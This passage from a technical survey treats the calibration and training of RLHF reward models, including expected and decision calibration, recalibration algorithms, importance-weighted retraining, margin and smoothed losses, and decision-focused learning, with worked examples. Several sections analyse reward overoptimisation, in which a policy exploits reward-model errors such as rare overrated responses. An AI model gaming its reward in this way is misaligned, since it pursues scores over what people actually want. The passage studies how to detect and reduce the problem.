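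These replies are convincing for best-of-N with a moderate $N$, which depends on quantiles that a large test set can cover. They are less convincing when a policy can search for high scores. Suppose a reward model is exact except for one response in a million, to which it gives an enormous score. A test set of 100,000 random pairs has only an 18% chance of containing such a response. Best-of-1,000 would draw one only 0.1% of the time, but reinforcement learning could make such responses common. Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed scores concerns this part of the distribution, so a low weighted loss on the base policy's responses cannot rule out that failure. Developers would have to search for such responses directly or collect comparisons on the optimised policy's outputs.

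## Decision calibration of preference probabilities

A scoring rule evaluates a preference model by its average loss. Calibration separately requires that people who act on the model's probabilities get, on average, the results those probabilities led them to expect.

### Ordinary calibration

A preference model is calibrated if the first response wins a share $v$ of all the comparisons to which the model gives a probability of $v$. With $z=1$ if the annotator prefers the first response and $z=0$ otherwise, the condition is $\mathbb{E}[z \mid p=v]=v$ for every prediction $v$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average departure from it:

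$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[z\mid p]-p\,\big|.$$

In practice, evaluators sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction with the share of wins in each bin, and average the differences.

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. The first response then always wins, so only a model that gives it a probability of 1 in every pair would look calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, therefore counts each pair in both orders and reverses the label the second time.

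ECE can also change sharply when predictions barely change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example that applies directly to preferences. Suppose that annotators are unanimous on every pair. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of 0, but a model that orders every pair correctly with tiny reward gaps, giving the winner 0.501 and the loser 0.499, has an ECE of 0.499. Binning makes the result depend on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. Ten equal bins reveal the second model's error because 0.5 is a boundary, while eleven hide it because both predictions fall into the middle bin.

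### Calibration for a class of decisions

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) starts with a company that sells a skin-disease classifier to hospitals with different treatments and costs. Full calibration requires that, among patients with the same predicted probability for every disease, each disease occurs exactly as often as predicted. The data needed to achieve this grows exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao and colleagues instead require only that the predictions be right for a specified class of decision-makers.

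A decision-maker has a loss $\ell(y,a)$ for taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and a rule $\delta$ that chooses an action from the predicted probabilities $\hat p(x)$. Predictions are decision calibrated if, for every loss and every rule in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\hat p(x)}\big[\ell(\hat y,\delta(\hat p(x)))\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*(x)}\big[\ell(y,\delta(\hat p(x)))\big],$$

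where $p^*$ is the true distribution of outcomes. The left side is the loss that the decision-maker would expect from the predictions, and the right side is the loss they actually incur.

Decision calibration gives two guarantees. The first is accurate loss estimation, which means that decision-makers know their average loss before they see any outcomes. The second is no regret, which means that the rule that would be best for a decision-maker's loss if the predictions were true does at least as well as the best rule for any other loss in the class. The second follows from the first because each of these rules has a true loss equal to its predicted loss, and no other rule has a lower predicted loss than the decision-maker's own.

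Older forms of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. For example, calibrating only the probability of the most likely outcome is enough for decision-makers who either name an outcome or accept a fixed loss for abstaining. Full calibration corresponds to all possible decision-makers.

The main result concerns decision-makers with at most $K$ actions. Such a person's rule divides the possible predictions into $K$ regions with flat boundaries, one for each action. Predictions are decision calibrated to within $\epsilon$ if, for every such division, the average errors in the regions add up to at most $\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues turn this test into a recalibration algorithm:

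1. Search held-out labelled data for the division into $K$ regions with the largest total error.
2. Stop if that total is at most $\epsilon$.
3. Otherwise, compute the average difference between outcomes and predictions in each region, and add it to every prediction there, keeping probabilities between 0 and 1.
4. Return to the first step.

Each correction lowers the squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm stops after $O(K/\epsilon^2)$ rounds. The number of labels it needs is polynomial in $K$, in the number of outcomes, and in $1/\epsilon$. The search in the first step is hard to do exactly, so the practical version smooths the boundaries and uses gradient descent.

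The algorithm was tested on a skin-disease classifier with seven categories, using three actions and 500 randomly generated losses. The gap between predicted and actual loss shrank within about five rounds, and accuracy rose by 0.4%. On ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 categories, the algorithm used 40,000 images for recalibration. It still helped, but less, and it needed more rounds and overfitted more easily.

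### How much recalibration is worth

A miscalibrated probability does harm only if correcting it would change a decision. Hu and Wu (2024) base Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) on this idea in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. For each decision task with payoffs between 0 and 1, they compute how much the average payoff would rise if the decision-maker replaced each prediction with the frequency with which the outcome actually occurred when that prediction was made. CDL is the largest such gain over all these tasks.

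In one of their examples, half of the predictions are 0.4 where the true frequency is 0.2, and the other half are 0.6 where it is 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, yet someone who chooses the more likely outcome loses nothing, because every prediction is on the correct side of one half. A developer who replaces a response only if the new one has at least a 70% chance of being preferred does lose, because the original predictions never reach that threshold. With corrected predictions, the developer would replace the response in half of the comparisons. If a wrong replacement carries a loss of 0.7 and a missed one a loss of 0.3, the correction reduces the average loss by 0.05 per comparison.

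Hu and Wu show that

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \le \mathrm{CDL} \le 2\,\mathrm{ECE},$$

so an ECE of 0.1 is compatible with a CDL anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. Where it falls depends on how the predictions are spread. If they cover the whole range and are all too high by $\epsilon$, a decision-maker with a given threshold errs only on the few predictions within $\epsilon$ of it. Each error costs at most $2\epsilon$, and about $\epsilon$ on average, so the total is about $\epsilon^2$. If the predictions bunch together, one badly placed threshold can turn nearly all of them into wrong decisions.

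Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, prove that no finite number of labels is enough to estimate CDL, because its definition allows a separate correction for every predicted value. This remains true if the corrections are limited to functions that never change faster than their input. If they are limited to increasing functions, the number of labels needed grows only as about $1/\epsilon^2$ for a precision of $\epsilon$.

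Pool Adjacent Violators, a simple algorithm from 1955, finds an increasing correction. It sorts the predictions, starts from the observed share of wins at each one, and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower prediction has the higher share. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result is at least as good as any other increasing correction under every bounded proper loss, so a developer can apply it without knowing the decision-maker's loss.

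An increasing correction never reverses the order of two predictions. When it is applied to preference probabilities with each pair counted in both orders, it either keeps the same favourite in each pair or creates a tie. It can therefore correct the size of the reward gaps, which matters under a KL penalty, but it cannot fix a ranking error.

Recalibrated probabilities may also fail to correspond to any rewards. Suppose that recalibration lowers 0.73 to 0.65 and 0.88 to 0.84, which shrinks a reward gap of 1 to 0.62 and a gap of 2 to 1.66. If A scored 1 above B and B scored 1 above C, the two smaller gaps now add up to 1.24, but the direct comparison of A with C implies 1.66, so no three scores fit both. The only continuous correction that always avoids this is to multiply every gap by the same constant. This is called temperature scaling, and it affects a KL-penalised policy in the same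 way as changing $\beta$.

### The decision-makers in policy optimisation

The simplest decision-maker compares two responses and replaces one with the other if the predicted preference probability exceeds a threshold. There are two outcomes and two actions, and the threshold divides the predictions into two regions. If the average error is zero on both sides of every threshold, the model must be calibrated in the ordinary sense, so exact decision calibration and exact ordinary calibration are equivalent for pairs. A developer could then know in advance how often annotators would prefer the replacement, and could not do better by using a threshold meant for someone with a different loss function.

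In best-of-N sampling, the action is to keep one of $N$ responses, and the outcome is which of them is truly the best. The reward model's scores yield a probability for each response through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. Under decision calibration, the predicted rate of choosing the best response would equal the actual rate, averaged over prompts. The approximate guarantee weakens as $N$ grows, because the permitted error is $\epsilon$ times the size of the loss, which is $\sqrt{N-1}$ when every wrong choice has a loss of 1. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the predicted rate may be wrong by 1.7 percentage points for $N=4$ and by 32 points for $N=1{,}000$. The labels are also much more expensive, since annotators must find the best of $N$ responses.

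A third class of decision problems varies the temperature $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty. For a prompt with two responses, the action is the probability of producing the first, and $p$ is the probability that annotators prefer the first. If the payoff is the chance that annotators prefer the response produced, minus the weighted KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the base policy's odds of producing the first response by $\exp((2p-1)/\beta)$. With calibrated predictions, a developer could compute the average objective correctly at every $\beta$, and a developer with $\beta=0.5$ would gain nothing by adopting the rule that is best for $\beta=0.1$.

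None of this holds if the payoff is the true reward. The reward gap is the logit of the preference probability, and the average of the logits generally differs from the logit of the average probability. Suppose a model predicts 0.88 for a group of pairs, half with a true probability of 0.78 and half with 0.98. The predictions are calibrated, but the implied reward gap is 1.99, while the average true gap is 2.58.

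Decision calibration fits a real policy even less well. The policy chooses among so many possible responses that no bound on the number of actions is useful. Zhao and colleagues also consider only rules that depend on the input through the predicted probabilities, whereas a language model conditions on the prompt and can learn to produce any feature of the text that the reward model overrates. Protection against rules that use this extra information requires multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many overlapping groups of cases. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated overall but wrong for patients with an unusual medical history. For a reward model, the groups might be long responses or answers to coding questions, and a developer would have to list them before the policy found one that was missing.

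### Calibrated and still wrong

A model that always predicts one half is perfectly calibrated on pairs counted in both orders, since exactly half of the entries are wins. It is useless for choosing. Best-of-N becomes random selection, and the KL-penalised policy stays at the base policy. In the four-response example, again by original calculation, it compares with the two faulty reward models as follows:

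| Reward model | ECE, uniform pairs | Regret, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0 | 0.99 |
| CD-swap | 0.077 | 0.60 |
| AB-swap | 0.077 | 0.04 |

CD-swap and AB-swap have the same ECE. They also make each prediction equally often, and the true frequency at each prediction is the same for both. Someone who sees only the predicted probability for a random pair therefore does equally well with either model, whatever their loss function, so no measure based on such decisions can detect the fourteen-fold difference in regret.

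Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, describe a rain forecaster that is certain and correct on 99% of days. On the other days, it predicts 49% when the true frequency of rain is 51%, and 51% when the true frequency is 49%. This forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, yet in every decision task it does at least as well as a perfectly calibrated one that always predicts 50%. They propose comparing two forecasters by the largest payoff advantage one has over the other in any task. This measure is closer to what a developer wants to know when choosing between two reward models, though it still concerns decisions on a fixed set of cases.

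Calibration on pairs does not prevent overoptimisation either, even when the model is informative. Consider one prompt with three possible responses (another original example):

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.34 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0.08 | 4 | 4 |

The model predicts that B beats A with probability 0.88 and that C beats B with probability 0.88. B actually beats A almost always, and C beats B only 2% of the time. Pairs of A and B are so much more common that the average win rate over both kinds of pair matches the predicted 0.88. The prediction for C against A is exactly right. The model is therefore calibrated to three decimal places on random pairs from the base policy, which makes it decision calibrated for every rule that uses only the prediction. But best-of-N reaches a peak true reward of 6.1 at $N=6$ and then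 falls towards 4, because larger samples nearly always contain C, which the model ranks highest.

Selection also favours responses whose scores are too high, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. Suppose each score is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with equal variances. The responses that best-of-N selects then have an average true reward of only half their average score. Halving every score corrects this, because the average true reward of responses with a given halved score equals that score.

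This last property is a stronger kind of calibration. If it holds for every prompt and every score, neither best-of-N nor the exact KL-penalised policy can overoptimise. Both reweight the base policy's responses using only their scores, so responses with equal scores keep their relative proportions, and their average true reward still equals their score. The property fails in the three-response example, where a score of 2 corresponds to a reward of 8 and a score of 4 to a reward of 4.

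Calibration is hard to verify among the highest-scoring responses, where it matters, because the expected calibration error (ECE) hides errors there just as ranking accuracy does. Suppose that a reward model is calibrated except on the top 0.1% of responses by score. It predicts that these will beat a random response 99% of the time, but they do so only 20% of the time. Those pairs add less than 0.002 to the ECE. Reinforcement learning can also change the proportions among responses with equal scores, and may shift towards the worse ones if they are easier to learn.

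### Measurements on reward models

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has four candidate responses. It left out the "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct. For each remaining prompt, it converted the scores of the four responses into probabilities that each was the best. It then pooled the probabilities and computed the ECE with ten equal bins.

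Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Calibration was most strongly related to the overall leaderboard score, though not perfectly. Among individual categories, the relation was strongest for safety and detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer entirely wrong.

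Part of the relation is built into the test. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one of four responses and is right with frequency $a$, its ECE is $(1-a)/2$, so among very confident models accuracy alone determines ECE. The scores may also have been converted to probabilities incorrectly. The formula printed in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four, but Bradley-Terry scores must be exponentiated first. If the computation followed this formula, the results do not measure the calibration of the probabilities that the models were trained to give.

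*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian final layer. The models started from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from existing reward models with up to 8 billion. The training sets held about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the test set was the original RewardBench. Expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.10 for all four methods. The smaller models' predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, and their more extreme predictions were slightly overconfident.

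These values are low partly because the study chose training settings only from those with an ECE below 0.05 on validation data. CD-swap's 0.077 would fit within the typical range. The study trained no policies, so it provides no evidence on whether better calibration leads to better ones. Wen and colleagues did train policies, and found that calibration error barely predicted their quality.

The reward itself can also be a probability distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The predicted preference is the probability that a rating drawn from the chosen response's distribution exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's. An optional second stage uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie parts of the scale to absolute quality.

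The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for a 27-billion-parameter generative reward model from DeepSeek. The quality labels changed the averages by less than one percentage point in either direction, so they hardly affect the ranking, even if they make the scores more meaningful. The preference probabilities count equal ratings as a win for neither response. If both responses are equally likely to get any of ten ratings, each beats the other with probability 0.45. When annotators must choose, these probabilities are too low unless one divides the remaining 0.10 between the two responses.

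### Calibration as a change of scale

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense in InfAlign, their 2024 method for training policies whose outputs will later pass through best-of-N or a similar procedure. For each prompt, the method draws responses from the base policy, scores them, and replaces each score with its quantile among those scores. It then transforms the quantiles with a function suited to the planned procedure and trains the policy with the usual KL penalty.

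If there are no ties, the quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on every prompt. A policy's average quantile is therefore its win rate against the base policy, as judged by the reward model, and a given $\beta$ has the same effect on all prompts. Heavy tails also disappear. If the quantile is the reward and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy makes no response more than about ten times as likely as the base policy does, however extreme the response's original score.

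Mapping scores to quantiles preserves the order of the responses, so it doesn't change best-of-N selection, ranking accuracy within a prompt or the tail excess. A terrible response with the highest score still has the highest quantile. The mapping usually destroys ordinary calibration. If the quantiles are read as Bradley-Terry rewards, the best and worst responses differ by only 1, which implies that annotators would prefer the best one just 73% of the time.

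## Training reward models with reweighted and decision-based losses

Mapping scores to quantiles changes a reward model after training. Developers can also change the training itself by choosing different pairs, giving pairs different weights or targets, or training directly for the quality of the resulting policy.

### Which pairs the loss averages over

With unlimited data and a flexible reward model, the choice of pairs doesn't matter as long as preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that it does matter once preferences depart from that model. Let $\pi$ be the policy that produces the responses, and give every response its own free reward. Setting the derivative of the average cross-entropy to zero gives, for each response $y$,

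$$P(y \succ \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big],$$

where the left side is the share of comparisons that $y$ actually wins against random responses from $\pi$. The best-fitting reward therefore gets each response's average win rate right, while its errors on individual pairs cancel out. If a different policy produces some of those opponents more often, the errors no longer cancel and the rewards have to change.

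Munos and colleagues give an example with three annotators who each have a consistent ranking of A, B and C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the policy produces all three responses equally often, each wins half its comparisons, so they all get the same reward. If B makes up 60% of the responses and A and C 20% each, A wins 57% of the time, B 50% and C 43%, so A gets the highest reward. If A is the most common response instead, C gets the highest reward.

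A model that takes both responses as input and predicts which is preferred avoids this problem, at least with unlimited data, because its best prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how common the pair is. But it doesn't score individual responses, so instead of maximising a reward, Munos and colleagues train a policy to produce responses that are preferred at least half the time over those of any competing policy.

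If the reward model is too simple, the choice of pairs to compare matters even when preferences fit Bradley-Terry perfectly. Suppose responses A, B and C have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The reward model can only multiply the feature by a slope. Training only on comparisons of A with B gives a slope of 2, and training only on comparisons of B with C gives a slope of −1. The table shows the policy regret (an original calculation) when the base policy produces all three responses equally often.

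| Training pairs | Slope | Regret, $\beta=1$ | Regret, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 2.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| B with C | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| All three pairs equally | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| None (base policy) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.89 |

Comparing only the two best responses leads to the worst policy, because a negative slope gives A the highest score. This is another reason to keep bad responses in the comparisons.

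### Weighting old comparisons towards the current policy

During optimisation, the policy moves away from the base policy that produced the labelled responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimisation as a result of this shift. They correct for it with importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. With $\pi$ for the current policy, the weight of a comparison is

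$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}.$$

A pair that the current policy would produce three times as often as the base policy counts three times as much. The weight is the same whichever response wins, so the loss stays proper. The method has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the base policy's responses, all with equal weight.
2. Optimise the policy against it with PPO, for 100,000 samples in most experiments.
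3. Compute the weights under the new policy and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons.
4. Continue PPO with the new reward model, now charging the KL penalty for moving away from the new policy instead of the base policy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

This requires no new labels or responses. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward network, three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stalled.

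With language models, the weights vary far too much to use directly. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so if the current policy makes every token 5% more likely, a pair of 106-token responses gets a weight of about 31,000. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. Weighting also reduces the effective number of comparisons. If rewards are normally distributed under the base policy, weighting for a KL-penalised policy at a divergence of $d$ nats reduces that number by a factor of $e^{4d}$. Ackermann and colleagues' 278,496 comparisons would then be equivalent to about 93 at 2 nats and fewer than two at 3 nats.

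In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 10 into 1.002 and a weight of 1/31,000 into 0.99, so the loss is almost unweighted.

The full method still did clearly better than PPO. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for PPO. On a chatbot task, the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose only from 66.1% to 69.5%. A further experiment on summaries separates some of the method's parts:

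| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, restarting the value function and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the gain came from changing the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model. The rest is only a little larger than the variation between repeated runs, and this experiment used one run per method. Ackermann and colleagues also did not retrain the reward model with equal weights, which would have shown whether the weights contributed anything. In another test, exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 all beat PPO, but larger exponents did no better than smaller ones. The results are good evidence for updating the KL penalty and perhaps for retraining, but they provide little evidence about importance weighting.

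Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), an earlier method, multiplies the DPO loss by the current policy's probability of both responses. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this probability is a correct importance weight only if the base policy produces all responses equally often. In their experiments, WPO beat DPO in three of four summarisation settings but did worse in both chatbot settings.

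### Collecting fresh labels

New comparisons of the current policy's responses can add information about responses missing from the data, which weighting can't do, and each new comparison gets full weight. Ackermann and colleagues mention this option but consider it too slow and expensive, and they did not compare it with weighting.

A cheaper alternative collects new responses without human labels. It draws ten responses per prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four responses, the method treats one of them as better than a response from another group. This method beat PPO in only one of four settings, so new responses don't help much without reliable labels.

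Retraining on fresh comparisons alone can also make the reward model unstable. In the example with one feature, a slope of 0.43 at $\beta=0.1$ leads to a policy that produces C 99% of the time and B most of the rest. New comparisons are then nearly all between B and C, and the slope falls to about −1. The next policy almost always produces A, so the next comparisons are between A and B, and the slope rises to 2. The policy then returns to C and the cycle repeats. Keeping the older comparisons, or limiting how far the policy moves in each round, can prevent this.

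### Margins, preference strength and label smoothing

Other losses keep the same pairs but use the labels differently. The table shows what a flexible model learns about a pair when 80% of annotators prefer the same response. The true reward gap for this pair is 1.39, and $g$ is the predicted gap in favour of the chosen response.

| Loss | Formula | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log\sigma(g)$ | 1.39 |
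| Margin, $m=1$ | $-\log\sigma(g-m)$ | 2.15 |
| Scaled by strength $s$, equal on both sides | $-s\log\sigma(g)$ | 1.39 |
| Scaled by strength $s$, three times as high in the minority | $-s\log\sigma(g)$ | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)$ | 1.05 |

Meta used a margin loss for Llama 2 in 2023, with larger margins for stronger preferences. A constant margin preserves the order of two responses but exaggerates the gap between their rewards. At $m=1$, it nearly doubles small gaps and adds about 1 to large ones. A different link function can still recover the true probability, but no single link works if the margin varies with the strength of the preference. In Meta's comparison, margins raised average ranking accuracy by only about half a percentage point, though the gain was larger on pairs where annotators had a clear preference.

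NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference project (2024) introduced the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each comparison by the annotated preference strength, from 1 to 3. Because this weight depends on the annotator's answer, the loss recovers the true preference probabilities only if annotators who favor either response have equally strong preferences on average. When a large majority also has stronger preferences than the minority, which seems likely for clear-cut pairs, the learned reward gap between the two responses is too large.

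Scaling may still help a limited reward model by giving more weight to large gaps. In the earlier one-parameter example, with true gaps of 1 and 4, tripling the weight of the pairs with the larger gap raises the estimates from 1.42 and 2.84 to 1.65 and 3.29. The new estimates are closer to those obtained by minimizing squared error in the gap itself.

In NVIDIA's comparison on about 7,000 pairs, the scaled loss scored higher on RewardBench than both the ordinary loss and a margin loss. Like Meta's test, this comparison measured the reward models' accuracy, not the quality of policies trained with them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) develops algorithms that use ratings in DPO.

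Label smoothing treats each label as if it were wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The best report for a true probability $q$ is then $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q$. This preserves the order of the probabilities, and a developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can solve for $q$. Smoothing also stops unanimous labels from pushing a reward gap to infinity, since no gap can exceed 2.2 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. But it shrinks large gaps much more than small ones. For example, true gaps of 2 and 6 become 1.42 and 2.18 at the same $\varepsilon$.

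Because of this uneven shrinkage, smoothed preferences, like most recalibrated probabilities, no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. By the theorem of Munos and colleagues, smoothing therefore makes the learned rewards depend on which policy produced the responses, even if they did not before. Constant margins have the same effect.

Smoothing also doesn't correct wrong labels. If annotators err at a rate of $\varepsilon$, the errors already shrink the gaps in the data, and smoothing shrinks them again. Recovering the true probabilities requires subtracting the second term of the smoothed loss instead of adding it, then dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$. The resulting loss falls without limit as the model grows more confident in an observed label.

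### Training on the decision itself

Decision-focused learning trains a prediction model on the cost of the decisions that follow from its predictions. Its best-known loss is the "smart predict, then optimize" (SPO) loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas. For choosing one response from a set, with $\hat y$ for the response that the reward model selects and $y^*$ for the best one, this loss is

$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(\hat y).$$

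As Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, explain, the SPO loss is neither convex nor continuous. Small changes in the scores usually leave the selected response the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore proposed a convex substitute. For choosing a response, it works out to

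$$\max_y\Big[\big(r^*(y^*)-r^*(y)\big) - 2\big(\hat r(y^*)-\hat r(y)\big)\Big].$$

This loss is zero if the best response outscores every other response by at least half the true gap between them. With two responses, it is a margin loss whose margin grows with the strength of the true preference, which gives some theoretical support to the margins used for Llama 2.

This loss needs the true rewards, but a preference dataset records only which response won. The equivalent information is usually available in decision-focused learning. For example, *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) trains on problems whose true parameters are known afterwards.

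Under a KL penalty, regret changes smoothly with the scores, so it does have a useful gradient. With $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ for the error and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that is optimal under $\hat r$, differentiating the regret formula gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Regret}}{\partial \hat r(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\hat\pi(y)\,\Big(\Delta(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]\Big).$$

Training on regret would correct each response's error in proportion to how often the optimised policy $\hat\pi$ produces that response, and ignore any error common to all responses. Up to a constant factor, the regret gradient equals the gradient of the average squared error in the reward gap between two responses from $\hat\pi$, with $\hat\pi$ held fixed. Training on regret therefore amounts to continuously refitting the reward model on the optimised policy's own responses. Importance weighting approximates the same distribution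 of responses but measures errors by cross-entropy. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) derives a comparable result for linear and quadratic optimisation problems, where the regret gradient keeps only the parts of the prediction error that affect the decision.

In the one-feature example, the slope that minimises regret is 0.33 at $\beta=1$ and 0.08 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=1$, the regret is 0.25, hardly better than the 0.26 from cross-entropy on all pairs. At $\beta=0.1$, the regret is 0.76, compared with 0.98 from cross-entropy. No slope can rank B first, so small scores are better under strong optimisation because the policy still produces B some of the time.

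A reward model trained this way suits only one level of optimisation pressure. The slope that is best at $\beta=1$ has a regret of 0.95 at $\beta=0.1$, which is worse than leaving the base policy unchanged. This is a drawback for developers who want to reuse the reward model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contrasts RLHF, which builds one reward into the language model, with selecting among samples at deployment, which keeps the language model more general. A reward model meant for both must predict well over a wider range of responses.

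### When plain estimation wins

Elmachtoub and colleagues compared decision-based training with ordinary estimation for a broad class of smooth optimisation problems. Ordinary estimation fits the model by maximum likelihood and then optimises the decision. The decision-based method chooses the parameters that lead to the decisions with the lowest loss on the training data.

If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution, the regret of both methods falls in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of observations $n$ grows. For large $n$, ordinary maximum likelihood estimation is better, in that its regret is no more likely than that of the decision-based method to exceed any given level. This is because regret is approximately quadratic in the parameter error, and maximum likelihood estimates the parameters as precisely as the data allow.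 The decision-based method ignores information that doesn't affect the cost, so its estimates are noisier.

If the model is misspecified, the ranking of the two methods reverses. With unlimited data, the decision-based method finds the parameters that lead to the best decisions, so it does at least as well as maximum likelihood, though neither method's regret may fall to zero.

Two later papers show that ordinary estimation can still do better than decision-based training when the model is slightly wrong. This limits the results above, which taken literally would favour decision-based training almost everywhere, since hardly any model is exactly right. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) proves that with finite data, ordinary estimation can still be less likely to produce very large regrets when the model is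 nearly correct. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the misspecification with the random error from limited data, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Ordinary estimation does better if the misspecification is much smaller than this error, and decision-based training does better if it is much larger. If they are about equal, either method can do better, because ordinary estimation has lower variance and decision-based training has lower bias. The paper also shows that some kinds of misspecification have almost no effect on the decision.

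The theorems don't transfer directly to reward models. They assume that only one setting of the parameters is optimal, whereas a large neural network can represent the same reward in many ways. They also assume that the loss from any decision can be computed from each observation. With single comparisons, this is possible if the goal is a high win rate, but not if the goal is high true reward.

The theorems suggest a practical test. A developer can keep collecting comparisons of the optimised policy's responses and see whether the reward model's errors on them keep shrinking. If they do, the main problem is a lack of data, and cross-entropy is a good choice. If the errors level off well above the noise in the labels, the model is probably misspecified, and a decision-based loss can help more.

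### Policy-aware training of language models

Several recent methods take the policy into account while learning the reward. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a two-level version. The lower level adjusts the policy to maximise the reward, and the upper level adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy fits human preferences better. The upper level has to account for how the optimal policy changes with the reward. This usually requires second derivatives and, for a large model, a lot of computation. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that avoids second derivatives and applies it to language-model fine-tuning.

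With a KL penalty, the formula for the optimal policy removes the lower level altogether. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from a reward model's preference loss on responses drawn from its own optimal policy, and shows that this equals a loss on the policy alone. For pairs, it is the DPO loss on the policy's own responses, much as in SAIL, a method from 2024. With $L$ for the expected loss on a pair, the gradient is the average of

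$$\nabla L + L\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1 \mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

over pairs from the current policy. The first term improves the predictions. The second makes the policy less likely to produce responses whose comparisons are hard to predict, however good those responses are. The gradient of regret has no such term, so a loss on the policy's own responses is not the same as regret, even though both use the same responses. Dropping the second term brings the two closer.

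*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) alternates between improving the policy with a method such as PPO and updating the reward model on synthetic comparisons built from human demonstrations. This keeps the reward model updated as the policy changes without new preference labels, but it requires demonstrations of good behaviour.

DPO also has a version of the sampling problem. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that such methods treat all the data as if the optimal policy had produced them, and so treat differences between policies as chance. It proposes recording which policy produced each response. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a related approach for language models, with a loss that combines the DPO term with a penalty for later departures from the optimal policy. In both papers, "regret" means how far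 the behaviour in the data falls short of the optimal policy, not the harm from an imperfect reward model.

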